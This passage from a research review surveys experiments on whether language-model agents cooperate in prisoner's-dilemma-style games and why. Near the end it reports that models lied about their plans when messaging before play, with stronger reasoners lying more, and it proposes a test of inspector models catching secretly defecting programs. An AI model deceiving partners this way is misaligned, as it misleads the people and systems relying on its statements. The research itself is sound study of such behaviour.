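But when Mirror meets its own copy, its text doesn't determine what happens, because it would be consistent for both to share or for both to take. Two FairBots avoid this problem through Löb's theorem, but here the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, simply decided that both share. Glass calls this a disposition of the arena rather than a property of the strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same pairings and agreed with nearly all of the 81 decisions, including this one. Perhaps capable models naturally resolve such cases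 in favour of cooperation, but developers may also have trained all three to be nice.

The cooperators also had different standards of fairness, and reading each other better doesn't remove that difference. One of the top three strategies punishes anyone who shares with takers, including players who share with everybody. Another punishes anyone who would take from players who share with everybody. These two strategies therefore take from each other. Under strong selection, the players who share with everybody went extinct in about 80% of the starting populations and were protected in the other 20%.

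### Separating the causes of cooperation

A model that cooperates may be repeating what it has read about the prisoner's dilemma, or following a hint in the prompt. It may also have learned to be nice in general. Only some causes would matter for a logical handshake, so the most useful experiments change one feature of the situation at a time:

| Possible cause | What researchers can change | What they would expect to see |
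|---|---|---|
| Imitation of familiar text | Describe the game in unfamiliar words | The model plays differently |
| Trained niceness | Give the model a new partner every round | It cooperates as much as before |
| A hint in the prompt | Remove the hint | It cooperates less |
| Favouring a copy | Replace the copy with an equally correlated stranger | It cooperates less |
| Strategic reasoning | Change the payoffs or the chance of another round | It cooperates more when that pays better |

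*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) illustrates why the prompt matters. In one of the paper's games, two Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but makes 0.9. Either could then make about 1.2 by raising its own bid to 0.35, so the game is much like a prisoner's dilemma.

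When the prompt told the agents to consider only the current round, they played the equilibrium. When it told them to maximise their profit over many rounds, they changed their bids slowly, and the results depended on their opening moves. With a third prompt, they came close to the best joint outcome. Yao and colleagues conclude that the agents tend to cooperate if they get the chance, in this game and in a *Cournot game*, where firms choose how much to produce. But the experiment mainly shows that the model can follow instructions for cooperating, because the third prompt explained that everyone gains if all lower their bids and told the agents to signal with a low bid, match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one.

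Some models seem to cooperate by default. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares games with a fixed partner to games with changing partners. A strategic player has less reason to cooperate with someone it may not meet again. Yet Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models remained highly cooperative in both cases, and Llama and Phi models cooperated more when their partners changed.

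Another way to test for strategic reasoning is to use a game with no dilemma. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) pairs the prisoner's dilemma with a "harmony game", in which cooperating is the dominant move and gives everyone the best outcome. Models that don't reason before answering seemed sophisticated in the prisoner's dilemma, but they cooperated only about 60% of the time in the harmony game. They were probably matching patterns in both games.

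A model that answers without reasoning can also change its behaviour for no apparent reason, so a single cooperation rate is weak evidence of how it generally behaves. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varies how many past rounds a model can see. In one dilemma, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100% of the time when it saw no past rounds, 0.2% when it saw one, 99.3% when it saw three and 0% when it saw five.

Varying the length of the game gives better evidence of strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and told the models how likely each game was to end. Gemini's cooperation fell to 2.2% when the game was likely to end soon, while OpenAI's model kept cooperating, according to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*. Gemini responded as a selfish strategist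 should, but OpenAI's model looks more like the models that cooperate by default.

Tewolde and colleagues found that changing the chance of another round made little difference in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They note that Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, where they also tested models without the game's usual wording. But Tewolde and colleagues only tried chances between 70% and 90%. With their payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation whenever the chance is at least 50%, so even a perfect strategist had no reason to change its behaviour within that range.

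The experiments suggest that different models cooperate for different reasons. Niceness and hints explain much of the cooperation in repeated games, especially among weaker models. They don't easily explain why models that defect against strangers cooperate with similar partners, or why these models accept lower similarity scores when the rewards for cooperating are higher. Some of those models may have learned this reasoning from human writing about superrationality, but they can at least apply it to new payoffs.

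### Would much more capable agents do the same?

Most of these experiments don't include the strongest models of late 2026. Kundu and colleagues, for example, chose theirs partly to keep costs down. Even the strongest models are far less capable than the superintelligences that Yudkowsky and Soto disagree about. If AI became that capable, cooperation based on calculating one's own payoff seems more likely to last than cooperation based on trained niceness, since a selfish agent loses nothing by keeping it. But it would last only if the agents were actually alike or could actually read each other, and a more capable agent would presumably stop trusting similarity scores based on coin tosses.

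Some evidence also suggests that more capable models deceive more often. In one preregistered experiment, models could message each other before playing games similar to the prisoner's dilemma. All of them misrepresented their plans in at least some conditions, generally more often when they stood to gain from it, and the better reasoners tended to lie more. This pattern worries Soto, although the experiment didn't test whether equally capable partners could catch the lies.

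None of the experiments measures which ability grows faster. Kundu and colleagues gave their models a similarity score, and Glass's judge always saw the strategy that a player would really follow. In the inspection model described earlier, cooperation is the better choice only if an inspection catches defectors more often than it wrongly accuses cooperators, by a margin of more than a third. Researchers could estimate this margin for language models by having one model write programs that either cooperate or secretly defect, having an equally capable model inspect them, and repeating this with stronger and stronger pairs. A margin that grew with ability would support Yudkowsky, and one that stayed flat or shrank would support Soto. The result might not carry over from short programs to agents that have to inspect each other's neural networks.
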